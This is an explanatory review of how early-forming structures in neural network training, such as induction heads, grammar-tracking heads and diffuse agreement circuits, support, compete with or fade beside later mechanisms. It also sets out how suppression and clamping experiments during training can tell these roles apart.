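# Early-forming structures in neural network training that support later mechanisms and then fade

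## What an early structure can be to a later one

Structures inside a neural network form, change and sometimes disappear during training, and one that the network relied on heavily early in training may have no role by the end. It may have helped a later mechanism form, hindered it, or had no effect on it. This history is easy to miss because most interpretability research (the study of how networks compute their outputs) examines only the fully trained model, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues note in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023).

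### Training, heads and circuits

At each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can compare checkpoints to see roughly when a structure appeared and when it declined.

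Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other units) in layers. Each token has a representation that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to each token it can attend to and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. Most transformers also contain feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which work on one token at a time. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) defines a circuit as a connected subgraph of attention and MLP operations.

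The induction circuit is the best-known example. Given the sequence A 0 B 1 A, it predicts 0, because 0 followed A earlier. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of this form, with images of characters for the letters and arbitrary labels for the digits. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next position, so the position holding 0 also contains information about the A before it, and the position holding 1 contains information about B. In the second layer, an induction head at the final A attends to the second position, because the information copied there matches A, and copies the 0 to the output. Singh and colleagues measure the strength of an induction head as its attention from the fifth token to the second minus its attention from the fifth to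 the fourth.

The circuit formed abruptly during training. Accuracy first stayed at about 50%, which a network can reach by splitting its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Guessing among all five possible labels would give 20%. Then the loss fell steeply and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels for every sequence, so storing the pair "A goes with 0" would have been useless. The network had to use in-context learning (ICL), working out the answer from the examples in the sequence without any change to its weights. If A had gone with 0 throughout training, the network could have used in-weights learning (IWL), storing the association in its weights and answering correctly without an example. Many datasets permit both, and in some small transformers ICL appears and then fades as training continues.

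Which solution a network settles on also depends on regularization, a pressure during training that favours some solutions over others for reasons besides their fit to the data. It often takes the form of an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λR

Here R measures some property of the network and λ sets how much that property counts. Training pushes R down when λ is positive and up when λ is negative. In weight decay, or L2 regularization, R is the sum of the squared weights, so training favors smaller weights. R can also target one particular structure. Chen and colleagues used it to measure the heads' attention between grammatically linked words, so they could suppress or promote that pattern by changing the sign of λ.

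### Four roles

A researcher could determine an early structure's role by training the same network twice, preventing the structure from forming in the second run, and checking how this affects the later mechanism.

Repeating a training run while preventing the early structure from forming shows how that structure affected the later mechanism. If the later mechanism fails to form in this second run, or forms late or weakly, the early structure supported it. A supporting structure is a *scaffold* if the later mechanism no longer needs it once formed. If the later mechanism forms sooner or stronger in the second run, or forms only there, the early structure was a *competitor*. If the later mechanism is unchanged, the early structure was a *by-product*. A *vestige* is whatever remains of an early structure after it has lost its function. It can be the remains of a scaffold, a competitor or a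 by-product, and the second run would show which.

A scaffold must become dispensable, which excludes some obvious candidates. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head to find its match every time the finished circuit runs, so the previous-token head is a permanent part of the mechanism.

Sometimes an early structure affects only how soon a later one forms, and a toy model from Singh and colleagues shows why. The model's output is the product of three learned parts. If these are single numbers a, b and c, and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)² and each step changes a in proportion to (1 − abc) × bc. While b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and a hardly moves. If b and c are fixed at 1, a gets the full correction from the start. Singh and colleagues then tried the equivalent in a transformer with a single active head in its second layer, supplying the first layer's computation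 throughout training so that the network didn't have to learn it. The steep part of the fall in loss took about 75,000 iterations, compared with about 200,000 when the network had to learn everything together.

An early structure can support one later mechanism and compete with another. When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammar-tracking attention heads throughout training, their language model failed to acquire complex grammatical abilities, but suppressing the same heads only briefly at the start improved the model for a time. They conclude that the heads were a prerequisite for those abilities and also competed with another useful strategy. Whether a structure is a scaffold or a competitor therefore depends on which mechanism and which period of training is being considered.

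Subplate neurons, a mostly temporary population of cells beneath the developing cortex of mammals, are a precedent from developmental biology. According to the review *Subplate Neurons as an Organizer of Mammalian Neocortical Development*, when experimenters destroyed these cells early, axons from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, failed to innervate the cortex. Luhmann, Kirischuk and Kilb (2018), in *The Superior Function of the Subplate in Early Neocortical Development*, cite an estimate that only 10–20% of the cells persist into adulthood. An early study of human and monkey brains called the persisting cells a "vestige" of the embryonic layer. That term may understate their importance, since surviving subplate neurons still have working connections to other cells.

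### Four fates

What an early structure did for a later mechanism is a separate question from what became of the structure. Both scaffolds and by-products might disappear or remain with a new function.

Training may simply dismantle an early structure. In the transformers studied by Singh and colleagues, the first-layer heads initially lowered the loss through a direct path to the output, perhaps by using fixed associations between an earlier token and a prediction. This contribution had disappeared by the end of training. Cutting the direct path while leaving the induction circuit intact then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The heads themselves remained, and some serve as previous-token heads in the finished circuit. Comparing checkpoints shows when the contribution declined, but not whether the direct path helped the induction circuit form, since every checkpoint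 comes from a run that had that path.

Reuse in a new role is better documented, and in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. To compute a head's function-vector score, they took its average output on prompts for one task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. They then followed individual heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended as strong function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which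 fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that induction was a stepping stone to function-vector heads, though they point out that some of these heads had low induction scores all along. They also consider an alternative, in which function-vector heads combine induction with other mechanisms and their induction scores drop only because their attention has become more varied. Disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously damages in-context learning, which counts against this alternative. The most direct test of the stepping-stone idea would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop, but they leave this to future work. Without that test, the checkpoints show that heads were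 reused but provide little evidence about whether induction was necessary.

An early structure may also stay in place while a later computation overrides its output. The closest example comes from *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), which trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. A crude rule that predicts "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words does well on ordinary test items but fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT scored well on ordinary items early in training but began to handle such pairs only much later.

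Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against the idea that two separate subnetworks, a crude one and a better one, had competed until the better one won. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork they extracted, including those that failed on the deceptive pairs, whereas competing subnetworks should have had few heads in common. The same nine were present just before the model began to improve on such pairs, and four of them attend to words that the two sentences share. The smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on the deceptive pairs grew sharply as the model improved, whereas under competition it should have shrunk.

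So BERT kept the early heads and added others that use their output. When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned away 70% of the components, the remaining network behaved like the crude rule, still fairly accurate on ordinary items but almost always wrong on deceptive ones. The full model thus overrides the early heads' answer, but it still needs their output. Disabling one of the nine heads in the full model cut accuracy on sentences with swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 45.4%, and disabling three together cut it to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary items fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. On this evidence, the nine heads look like permanent parts of the later mechanism rather than a scaffold.

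Finally, an early structure might be a vestige, though this possibility has the least evidence in neural networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that vestiges might exist, comparing them to the human tailbone, but do not claim to have found one. Vestiges are hard to identify partly because the usual test can make them look essential.

### What ablating a finished network cannot show

Researchers usually test a component's importance by ablation. They replace its output in a trained network with zero or its average value and check whether performance drops. Chen and colleagues argue that this test can mislead even about the component's role in the trained network, and that it does not show what the component did earlier in training.

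Chen and colleagues worry that entanglement can make ablations of a trained network misleading. An early head might still add a signal v to the running representation long after anything uses v, while a later component has come to add −v. The two cancel, and the network performs as though neither existed. Ablating the early head leaves −v, which disturbs everything downstream and lowers performance. It would be natural to infer that the network relied on the head, even though the head was only a vestige. Observing the trained network without ablating anything gives even weaker evidence, because a conspicuous structure may be a side effect of training that never mattered to performance, which evolutionary biologists call a spandrel. Chen and colleagues had some reason for suspicion in their own case, because the strength of the grammar-tracking attention did not correlate with the models'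 abilities across training runs with different random seeds.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance when several components do the same job. Singh and colleagues disabled the second-layer heads of their finished network one at a time. Only disabling the strongest head made a visible difference, of about one percentage point, because the remaining heads together could compensate for its loss. Yet keeping that head and disabling all the others also gave about 98% accuracy. Testing the heads only one at a time might therefore have made them all seem unimportant.

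The result also depends on the measure. *Not All Attention Is Equal* repeats a widely held view that induction heads are a primary mechanism of ICL. Much of the early evidence for this view compared the loss late in a long text with the loss near its beginning. Yin and Steinhardt instead measured accuracy on new tasks after ten worked examples, and they did not ablate induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as model size increased.

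None of this shows what the network needed while it was learning. A scaffold is by definition dispensable once the later mechanism exists, so ablating it at the end of training may do no harm, and the same is true of many by-products. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that large models can do without their induction heads doesn't settle whether those heads were indispensable at step 10,000 or never mattered to the function-vector heads. The heavy damage in the BERT experiments doesn't prove that the later heads could have formed only on top of the early ones, because a network deprived of the early heads from the start might have formed the later ones another way.

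To settle such questions, researchers have to intervene during training, either by suppressing the structure or by clamping it (holding chosen weights or activations at set values). Singh and colleagues did this with their apparently redundant heads by training networks in which only one of the eight second-layer heads was active from the first step. Each head reached near-perfect accuracy on its own, so the others were not necessary, but learning was slower and the sudden improvement came later. The extra heads had therefore sped up learning, which ablating the final weights could not have revealed.

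## Establishing what fades and what stays

Researchers have to establish that something faded, and what it was, before asking what an early structure did for a later one. If induction seems to have faded from a network, the network may no longer complete repeated patterns, it may complete them with different attention heads, or the original heads may now do something else.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to track three things across checkpoints. The first is the behaviour, usually measured as accuracy on test inputs. The second is the set of components that carry it, such as the heads whose attention matches the induction pattern. The third is the function of those components, measured by how much the behaviour changes when researchers alter or remove them at each checkpoint. In small transformers where in-context learning fades, researchers track the behaviour of each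 strategy separately, using test sequences designed for this purpose. In image classifiers, they have tracked components by following the rise and fall of neurons selective for one class.

### What checkpoints and screens can hide

A structure that appears and disappears between two saved checkpoints leaves no record. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with Mary, and checked which name each model preferred. The 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name about half the time at first, only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000, and almost always by the end of training. The public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, and the model had begun to recover by the next one.

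Comparing the first and last checkpoints would show only improvement. The model's overall loss would too, since it fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. To locate the low point more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin used another run of the same size with checkpoints every 50 steps. In that run, the low point was at step 2,850.

Public checkpoints can also start too late to show what preceded a mechanism. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads through up to ten checkpoints in each of three language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have about one billion parameters each, while OLMoE has seven billion but uses only about one billion for any given token. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, for example, comes after 20 billion tokens of training and already contains at least five induction heads.

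Even with closely spaced checkpoints, a study can miss a fading structure by looking at the wrong heads. A natural way to study a circuit's history is to find its heads in the finished network and trace them back through training, but this leaves out heads that mattered only early on.

### Induction with changing heads

Xu avoided this by scoring every head at every checkpoint, on sequences of random tokens containing the pattern A B … A. The score, called selectivity, is a head's attention from the second A to the B after the first A, divided by a baseline for attention spread evenly over other positions. Heads scoring at least 50 counted as induction heads. A falling score could come from drift in the measure, so Xu also scored Pythia's heads on randomly chosen target positions at five checkpoints. The 99th percentile of those scores stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1.

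Tracing only the final heads back suggests a circuit that forms early and then fills in. In all three models, about two-thirds of the final induction heads had passed the threshold within the first 2% of training. But other heads had passed it too. To compare the early and late sets, Xu used the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(E, L) = |E ∩ L| / |E ∪ L|

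Suppose 12 heads pass early, 12 pass late, and 6 pass both times. Then 18 different heads passed at least once, and the overlap is 6/18, or one third. Tracing the 12 late heads back would show that half of them were already present early, but it would miss the 6 that dropped out.

The overlap between the circuit at the first checkpoint where any head passed and the circuit at the last checkpoint was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. These circuits contain only a handful of heads, so a single head can change the overlap considerably. Two shared heads out of seven give 0.29, and three would give 0.43. A low overlap also doesn't prove that anything faded, because a circuit that starts with one head and gains two more has an overlap of one third. OLMo's overlap was low because its circuit grew in this way,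 gaining heads and losing none.

In the other two models, strong heads did fade. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest heads at the first checkpoint fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Pythia's second-strongest early head fell from 164 to about the threshold. Meanwhile, one OLMoE head rose from 25 to 165, and a Pythia head that was missing from the early circuit reached 113.

A lower score shows that a head's attention has changed, but the head may still contribute to induction. Xu therefore removed the faded heads and measured accuracy on the random sequences. Removing Pythia's three faded heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but did not lower it at the end of training. By then all three had become attention sinks, heads that send much of their attention to the first token whatever the text.

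Removing OLMoE's faded heads lowered the score by 10.3 points early in training and by 4.0 at the end. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Finding that occurrence is a step in induction, so these heads had taken on a different role in the same circuit. Xu found support for this in an OLMoE head that had detected duplicates at every checkpoint and had never shown the induction pattern. Removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Another faded OLMoE head became a sink, and removing it made almost no difference. A head's new role therefore predicted its later importance better than the type of model did.

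The accuracy figures cast doubt on the claim that induction itself persisted. Accuracy on the random sequences was only about 4–5% at the final checkpoints. Removing a few heads had earlier lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so it must have been above 10% then and has at least halved since. Xu's conclusion that the capability is stable while its heads change rests mainly on the steady number of heads with the induction pattern. Xu had only one training run of each model, and expects the particular heads that fade to differ between runs.

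### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Many of the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied had high induction scores early in training and later changed function. Accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, and it kept rising through this change as function-vector scores grew.

By the end of training, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. In most models, though, function-vector heads still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

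The reuse of induction heads as function-vector heads doesn't show that function-vector heads depended on them, as Xu's findings on attention sinks illustrate. Pythia's three faded induction heads became sinks, but so did more than half of all its heads, most of which had never passed the induction threshold. A head therefore doesn't need to have been an induction head to become a sink, and the same may be true of becoming a function-vector head. Induction and function-vector heads also sit in neighbouring layers, where heads may suit both roles for reasons unrelated to their history.

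The same curves are also compatible with competition between the two mechanisms. If the function-vector mechanism took over heads that induction was using, a network without induction might have developed function vectors sooner.

Yin and Steinhardt traced back heads that ended up as function-vector heads, so their result doesn't give the proportion of early induction heads that later took on a different function. Xu's results don't give it either, because Xu had no category for function-vector heads and tested only random tokens. Some of the heads Xu classed as sinks may have other functions on ordinary text.

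### An agreement circuit that becomes sparser

A circuit can also lose components while the behaviour barely changes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They studied one run of the one-billion-parameter model and ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Through step 512, every model's accuracy was below 2%. By step 2,000 the median accuracy of the ten smaller runs was 96.9%, and at the end of training it was 91.7%.

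To measure the function of a set of components, Yao and colleagues used the agreement gap G. This is the average log of the ratio between the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence and the probability of the other verb, so G is positive when the model favours the right one. They then defined two quantities:

necessity = (G − G_averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

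G_averaged is the gap after replacing the components' activations with their averages. G_swapped is the gap after replacing them with activations from the other sentence in the pair, and G_other is the gap when the model reads that other sentence. The circuit for the finished one-billion-parameter model, assembled partly by hand, has 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging its activations lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, for a necessity of 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Swapping them lowered the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the other sentence, for a sufficiency of 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

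At each checkpoint they also ranked the neurons active at the subject noun and estimated how many of the top-ranked ones it took to reach 50% on both measures. In the larger model it took 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 were among the earlier 42. But the count was back at 41 by step 50,000, and in two of the smaller runs it jumped after sudden spikes in the loss. Still, most runs needed fewer neurons at the end than they had soon after learning the task.

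The attention heads changed as well. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's number to the verb position. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked through the main layer-15 head increasingly worked through the layer-13 head. The top three heads at step 2,000 differed from the top three at the end in all 11 runs.

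Yao and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis for future work, that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for the sparser one. Only the neurons that drop out of the count and the early layer-15 route could be temporary scaffolding, since the finished circuit still uses the rest. Nobody yet knows whether the layer-13 route would have formed without them, because the experiments altered only saved checkpoints. Training might equally have trimmed these neurons as by-products that never helped. Some may not have faded at all, because the count also falls when the top-ranked neurons account for more of the effect while the others contribute as much as before.

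### A temporary failure and its correction

In Dahiya and Blondin's experiments, by contrast, the behaviour itself went wrong for a time. The dip in accuracy also appeared in all nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model that they examined, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7% across these runs. But the dip concerned only the choice between the two names, and at the low point in the original run, the model's most likely next token was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

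Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over sentences in which no name repeats, the preference shifted towards the right name in all four runs they tested. They also replaced the information these heads received from the earlier position with information about a different name. The heads' output shifted towards that name, which suggests that the heads copy names.

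The finished 160-million-parameter model also has a head that lowers the repeated name's score. From the final position, this head directs 93% of its attention to the name's second mention. It directed less than 1% there at the low point and 85% after another 1,000 steps.

To see whether this head's late development explained the dip, Dahiya and Blondin copied its weights from the finished model into the same head at the low point, leaving everything else unchanged. The right name's score minus the repeated name's score rose from −0.753 to 0.849, compared with 3.790 in the finished model. The transplant closed 35% of the gap between the low point and the finished model. It closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model.

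Two controls support this result. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap and slightly widened it in the smallest model. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the head wasn't just doing the right computation too weakly. The transplanted head also had to work from the early network's activations, so those activations already contained at least some of the information it needed.

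The dip thus ended as suppression came to override copying, so its end doesn't imply that the copying heads had faded. Some of the information behind the early error later became essential. Disrupting the network's representation of the repeated name's second mention raised the score difference by 0.953 at the low point but lowered it by 4.123 in the finished model. Replacing the representation with random values had nearly the same effects, so they came from losing the original information, not from what replaced it.

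A similar reversal can occur without a dip in performance. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 23. Replacing the representation of "23" with one from a different starting year improved predictions at step 1,000 and harmed them at the end of training, even in the 410-million-parameter model, which already performed above chance at step 1,000. Dahiya and Blondin did not find this reversal in subject–verb agreement.

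It is still unknown whether copying helped suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the network can copy the repeated name, but also that the training data might determine the order in which the two form. Copying clearly harmed predictions at step 2,000, but it wasn't necessarily a competitor of the suppressing head, because the errors it caused may have driven that head to form. The transplant can't settle this because it supplies a finished head and skips the training that produced it.

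### Two meanings of "scaffold"

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scaffold" differently, for features that persist. The study followed features through seven checkpoints in two Pythia models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. Its "carrier scaffold" consists of the 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Most were present by step 1,000.

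The carriers are more like a building's frame than its scaffolding. A temporary structure could hardly qualify as a carrier, because a feature present at steps 1,000 and 10,000 but gone by 40,000 would appear in only two of the six checkpoints. If later features do rely on the carriers, the carriers are permanent parts of the network, like the previous-token head in an induction circuit.

Stecher and colleagues have evidence that the finished models use these features. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of features with a comparable position in the final network but a shorter history raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap, but the difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. In the smaller model, 19 features accounted for nearly all of the effect, many of them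 responding to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the other 32 together changed the loss by about 0.001.

Even these persistent features changed in their effect on the network's representation after step 1,000, though the inputs that activated them were fairly settled by then. When Stecher and colleagues reset only that effect to its step-1,000 form in the fully trained smaller model, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features.

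They also report that by the end of training, 64% of the smaller model's active features belonged to a hierarchy rooted in the carriers. They built that hierarchy from overlaps between the sets of tokens that activate different features, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They never removed the carriers during training, so the later features might have formed without them.

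## Designing a suppression experiment that separates support from competition

Suppressing an early structure in a single training run is not enough to show whether the structure supports a later mechanism. If the later mechanism forms late, the structure may have supported it, or the penalty used to suppress the structure may have slowed all learning. If the mechanism forms on time, the structure may have been a by-product, or the mechanism may have formed by another route. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs several versions of the run, called arms, that differ only in the intervention. The six arms described here come from several studies, none of which used all six.

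### The six arms

Researchers should start every arm from the same initial weights, train it on the same data in the same order, and repeat the whole set of arms with several random seeds. One arm should be a reference run with no intervention. Researchers can use it to find when the early structure peaks and when the later mechanism forms, then time the interventions in the other arms accordingly.

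Suppressing the structure throughout training shows whether the later mechanism can form without it, but not when the structure mattered. To test that, a researcher can suppress the structure only after it has peaked. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) did this in an image classifier by starting the penalty at epoch 5 instead of epoch 0 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If the network needed the structure only while learning, late suppression should do little harm.

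The reverse arrangement is to suppress the structure early and then release it, as Chen and colleagues did by setting λ to zero after a chosen step. This shows any lasting effects of the structure's early absence. It also means the penalty is no longer acting on the network when the researcher measures the final result, as it would be if suppression continued throughout training.

Another arm applies an equally strong penalty to a structure with no plausible connection to the later mechanism. Matching the two penalties by how much each changes the weight updates is fairer than giving them the same λ, because with the same λ one may change the updates much more than the other.

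The last arm clamps the early structure, supplying it ready-made from the first step. Singh and colleagues showed in their study of induction heads that this is different from perfecting a part in saved checkpoints. When they gave each checkpoint of an ordinary run a perfect induction attention pattern, the ability to copy the right label still seemed to appear abruptly. When they held that pattern fixed throughout training, the network learned to copy smoothly. Copying therefore started slowly in the ordinary run because it had to develop alongside the other parts of the circuit.

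### Expected results for each role

The table gives the expected effect on the later mechanism, compared with the run without intervention. A shared subcircuit is a part of the network that the early and later strategies both use.

| Arm | Scaffold | Competitor | By-product | Shared subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Usual time and quality | Usual time and quality | Usual time and quality | Usual time and quality |
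| Suppression throughout | Late, weak or absent | Sooner or stronger, or forms only here | Unchanged | Late, weak or absent |
| Suppression after the peak | Unchanged once it can do without the scaffold | Sooner or stronger if competition continues, otherwise unchanged | Unchanged | Weaker, whenever suppression starts |
| Early suppression, then release | Late, with recovery unless a critical period has passed | Ahead at first, with a lead that may or may not last | Unchanged | Late, with recovery once the shared part forms |
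| Equal penalty on an unrelated structure | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Early structure clamped | Sooner | Late, weak or absent | Unchanged | Sooner, if the clamp supplies only the shared part |

A scaffold and a shared subcircuit give similar results in most arms. Suppressing the early structure after its peak distinguishes them, because the finished mechanism still uses a shared subcircuit but no longer needs a scaffold. However, an early structure can peak well before the later mechanism can work without it. Suppression that starts between those two points may do as much harm when the structure is a scaffold as when it is a shared subcircuit, so it is worth starting this arm at two or three different times.

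When mechanisms share a subcircuit, the result also depends on exactly what the researcher suppresses or clamps. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers in which two strategies share the second layer and compete over the first. Suppressing the shared layer would hurt both strategies, while suppressing one strategy's use of the first layer might help the other.

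Real structures may also fit more than one column, as the grammar-tracking attention in Chen and colleagues' language model did.

### Delay and final quality

"Late" and "weak" are different outcomes, and a study should measure both. Let T be the first step at which the later mechanism reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80% accuracy on a test that only this mechanism can pass, and let Q be its accuracy at the end of training. Then:

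delay = T (with intervention) − T (without)

change in quality = Q (with intervention) − Q (without)

A negative delay means the mechanism formed sooner. In Singh and colleagues' networks with a single active second-layer head, the delay was positive and quality barely changed.

Suppose that an early structure peaks at step 5,000, and that every run lasts 40,000 steps. The numbers in this table are invented:

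| Arm | Step at which accuracy reaches 80% | Delay | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10,000 | – | 96% |
| Suppression throughout | 26,000 | 16,000 | 95% |
| Suppression from step 6,000 | 10,500 | 500 | 96% |
| Suppression until step 6,000 | 15,500 | 5,500 | 96% |
| Equal penalty on an unrelated structure | 11,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Early structure clamped | 7,000 | −3,000 | 96% |

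Suppressing the structure throughout training delays the later mechanism by 16,000 steps, and the result with the unrelated penalty suggests that only about 1,000 of those steps are a general effect of adding a penalty. Suppression from step 6,000 onward changes almost nothing, so the later mechanism no longer needed the structure by then. Suppression until step 6,000 causes a delay of about 6,000 steps, as one would expect if the structure formed after suppression ended and the later mechanism then followed as usual. Clamping saves the time the network would otherwise take to build the structure. The structure is therefore a scaffold, but the later mechanism needs it only to form on time, and eventually reaches 95% without it.

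A change in a single result could overturn this conclusion. If suppressing the structure from step 6,000 had left the final accuracy at 60%, the structure would be a lasting part of the later mechanism. If the unrelated penalty had caused a delay of 15,000 steps, the experiment would provide little evidence that the structure had any role.

### A scaffold that researchers can add and remove

It makes sense to try such a scheme on a known scaffold, as a positive control, before using it on an unknown structure. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes one, a training aid that can be added to a small recurrent network and later removed.

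The network, an mLSTM with about 78,000 parameters, reads one token at a time and stores what it reads in a matrix, C. To store an item, it adds the product of a key vector and a value vector to C. To recall a value, it multiplies C by a query vector that should resemble the key. The task scatters key–value pairs among noise tokens, and the network must output a key's value when that key appears again. Accuracy stays near 3%, the chance level, for hundreds or thousands of steps. In some runs it then rises sharply to 90% or more, and in others it never rises.

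Noise makes the task hard to learn. Within about 200 steps, the effective number of independent directions in C falls from about 11 to 2.5. A few strong directions then dominate what the network reads, and different batches of examples give poorly aligned signals for adjusting the queries and keys. The aid, which Tambde had proposed in a blog post, evens out the strengths of these directions each time the network reads its memory. It uses five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, and NS₅(C) denotes the result.

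To take the aid away gradually, Aquino-Michaels had the network read from a mixture:

α NS₅(C) + (1 − α) C

With α at 1, the network has the full aid, and with α at 0, it is an ordinary mLSTM. Aquino-Michaels kept α at 1 for the first 1,400 of 2,000 training steps, then lowered it to 0 over the last 600. Of 16 seeds, 12 finished with accuracies between 95.4% and 99.8%, compared with 13 that succeeded when the aid stayed in place to the end. The additional failure was a seed that began to succeed only while the aid was being withdrawn.

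A second schedule avoided this problem by starting the removal only 200 steps after a run reached 80% accuracy. It then lowered α to 0 over the next 500 steps. Thirteen of 16 seeds succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%, though nine runs needed up to 900 extra steps to complete the removal. On a harder version of the task, with a vocabulary of 96 instead of 80, seven of eight seeds succeeded.

These runs correspond to several of the arms. Without the aid, which is equivalent to suppression from the start, only 8 of 16 seeds succeeded in 2,000 steps at the same constant learning rate. Removing the aid after success did no harm. Other changes to the memory served as the unrelated structure. Aquino-Michaels tested these with a learning rate that fell during training. With that schedule, 3 of 16 plain networks and 9 of 16 aided ones succeeded. Merely rescaling C gave 1 success in 16. A writing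 rule that kept the directions in C from collapsing gave 2 in 16, so preserving the stored information wasn't enough. Using the evened-out matrix to compute outputs, but ignoring it when computing the weight updates, gave none in 8.

Adding the aid after training to 12 networks that had stayed at chance rescued none of them, so its benefit came through training. Removing it abruptly from nine successful trained networks left seven still solving the task but lowered mean accuracy from 97% to 88%. Abrupt ablation alone would have exaggerated how much the networks depended on the aid, since they lost almost no accuracy when it was removed gradually and they could adapt.

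This control shows that the method can detect a scaffold. It is not evidence that networks form scaffolds on their own, because the experimenter added this one.

### What can mislead

A penalty may be damaging training in general if an equally strong penalty on an unrelated structure causes a similar delay, or if abilities unconnected to the penalized structure also decline. The way runs fail can also help identify the cause, because a collapse in accuracy below chance points to unstable training, whereas a missing scaffold would leave a run stuck on its plateau. Aquino-Michaels counted runs that stayed at chance separately from runs that collapsed below it, and found that 19 of 24 plain networks collapsed at the highest learning rate tested.

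Incomplete suppression can also make a scaffold look like a by-product. Researchers can detect it by measuring the structure at every checkpoint of the suppressed run and checking whether the effect grows with λ. They should use a different measure from the one in the penalty, because a network penalized for attending directly from one word to another might carry the same information through a third word. The penalized measure would then fall even though the function survived.

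Finding no effect from a weak intervention is little evidence that a strong one would also have none. In the recurrent network with the falling learning rate, one round of the Newton–Schulz calculation gave no successes in 16, compared with 3 for plain networks. Three rounds gave 6 and five gave 9. The drop at one round could easily be due to chance, but that result alone would not have suggested the benefit that appears at three rounds.

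A substitute mechanism is harder to spot, because the later behaviour may appear on time and work as well as usual. But the substitute depends on different components. If ablating the usual heads has no effect in the suppressed network, while ablating others destroys the behaviour, then the network has learned a different mechanism. A drop in the loss at an unusual time is another clue, and Chen and colleagues saw one when they suppressed grammar-tracking attention. If a substitute has formed, the early structure wasn't necessary for the behaviour, but it may still have been necessary for the mechanism that normally produces it.

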